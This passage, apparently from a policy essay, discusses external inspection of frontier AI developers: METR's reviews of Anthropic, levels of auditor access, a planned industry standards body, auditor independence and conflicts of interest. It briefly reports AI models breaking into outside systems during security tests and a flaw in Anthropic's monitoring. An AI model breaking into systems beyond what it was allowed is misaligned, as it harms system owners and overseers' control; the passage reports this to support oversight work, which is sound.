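METR's reviews have caught mistakes that Anthropic's own staff missed. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

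Preparing for an inspection can also expose problems before the inspectors arrive. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic staff were gathering transcripts for METR in August when they realized the search had missed some relevant ones, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

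### How much access an inspector needs

An inspector who only reads documents can judge B's argument but has to trust B's facts. Access to B's live systems would let the inspector check those facts, but also leak far more. Several proposals therefore define levels of access, so that readers of a finding know how much confidence it deserves.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors secure access to nonpublic information and sets out four levels of assurance. The first is a limited audit that every frontier developer should undergo. The second requires more access and is a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the highest level, auditors could trust their findings even if the company was trying to deceive them, but this would take methods that nobody has fully developed. In 2025, Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed a narrower review that would check whether a developer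 follows its own safety framework. They described minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of it.

Charnock and several coauthors separately proposed three levels of access to the model. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send questions and read answers. At the middle level, they get more information and control, and at the highest, they can examine the model's internal workings. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

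None of the three levels of model access would have exposed the flaw METR found in Anthropic's monitoring, because it was in the company's systems rather than its model. So B should match the access to each claim. To check a claim that the model can't do something, inspectors need a version without safeguards. To check claims about monitoring or training incentives, they need the live system or the training records. A report should state which level of access supported each finding.

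### The standards body that three rivals are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive called for coordinated testing in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They later decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported. It will apparently be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

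By early December, the companies had announced neither a launch nor a charter, so it is unclear who would govern the body, whether smaller developers could join, whether its testers would come from rival companies, and what would happen to a member that failed. INPO shows that an industry can found an effective inspection body within months if its leaders are frightened enough. Unlike INPO, however, this body would start without a federal regulator behind it.

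Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behavior by themselves. Someone also has to set standards, tell affected parties about failures and require companies to fix them. Congress could do some of this. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk has suggested peer review instead, with the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones testing each other's models before release. This would bring in more expertise, but companies would have to hand unreleased models to their closest rivals.

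### Auditors under the White House accord

The federal government has taken a more modest step. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On December 3, Reuters reported a White House announcement that six companies had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business.

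The accord is voluntary. The companies will have to choose their auditors a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. Even without those standards, an auditor can usefully check whether B does what it says it does. Judging whether B's approach is good enough is harder, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators.

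### How inspectors lose their independence

The most obvious threat to inspectors' independence is being paid by the company they inspect. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports that view. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change the system for a random selection of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors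 in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. AI developers could copy all three changes, although judging a safety case is much harder than measuring smoke, and few auditors are qualified to do it.

An inspector who takes no fee may still depend on being invited back. METR accepts no cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but any of the four developers in its pilot assessment could withdraw silently before approving the use of its nonpublic information. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that needing good working relationships affected its choices. It rarely fought redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central. METR stood by its conclusions and deserves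 credit for disclosing these choices, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed if METR had not needed to be invited back.

A fixed-term contract that prevents B from withdrawing access because it dislikes a finding would help. The inspector should also announce each review when it starts, so that everyone notices if it ends early. A legal right of access would be stronger still.

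Friendships and job prospects can have a similar effect. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. It also notes that METR has only about 35 employees, uses free access to the companies' models, and can't stay at Anthropic without Anthropic's consent. The points about size and consent are strong, but the essay goes too far in dismissing METR altogether, because METR has repeatedly published its view that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

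AI inspectors could handle such ties as financial auditors do, by disclosing them and keeping the people concerned off the job. B should also agree not to hire its inspectors for a year after the inspection, since an inspector who hopes for a job at B has a reason to be lenient. A cooling-off period before inspectors can join a rival protects B's secrets but doesn't remove that incentive.

Control over publication can undo all these precautions, so the contract has to limit it. Inspectors can also report on the redactions. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) read the passages that Anthropic planned to withhold and judged the redactions against four criteria. A neutral lawyer could judge the redactions in a peer review the same way and tell readers whether B had withheld a trade secret or just something embarrassing.

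Engineers from rival companies don't depend on fees from the company they inspect, but they may go easy on it in return for leniency when it inspects theirs. Five companies could avoid such direct exchanges by reviewing in a circle: A visits B, B visits C, C visits D, D visits E, and E visits A. A neutral body could change the order at random each year. A would still have an interest in delaying B's launch, so independent inspectors should lead the team and write the verdict.

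| Class | What visiting engineers from a rival could do | What independent inspectors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety conclusions | Challenge the argument | Publish a verdict on each claim |
| Incidents | Question the engineers who responded | Search the logs for incidents B left out |
| Evaluations | Suggest harder tests | Run them on the unreleased model |
| Safeguards and their flaws | Design and watch a staged emergency | Attack the live monitoring system |
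| Training methods and unreleased capabilities | Nothing | Read selected records on site and interview staff |
| Commercial plans | Nothing | Learn who will use the model and for what, but not when or at what price |
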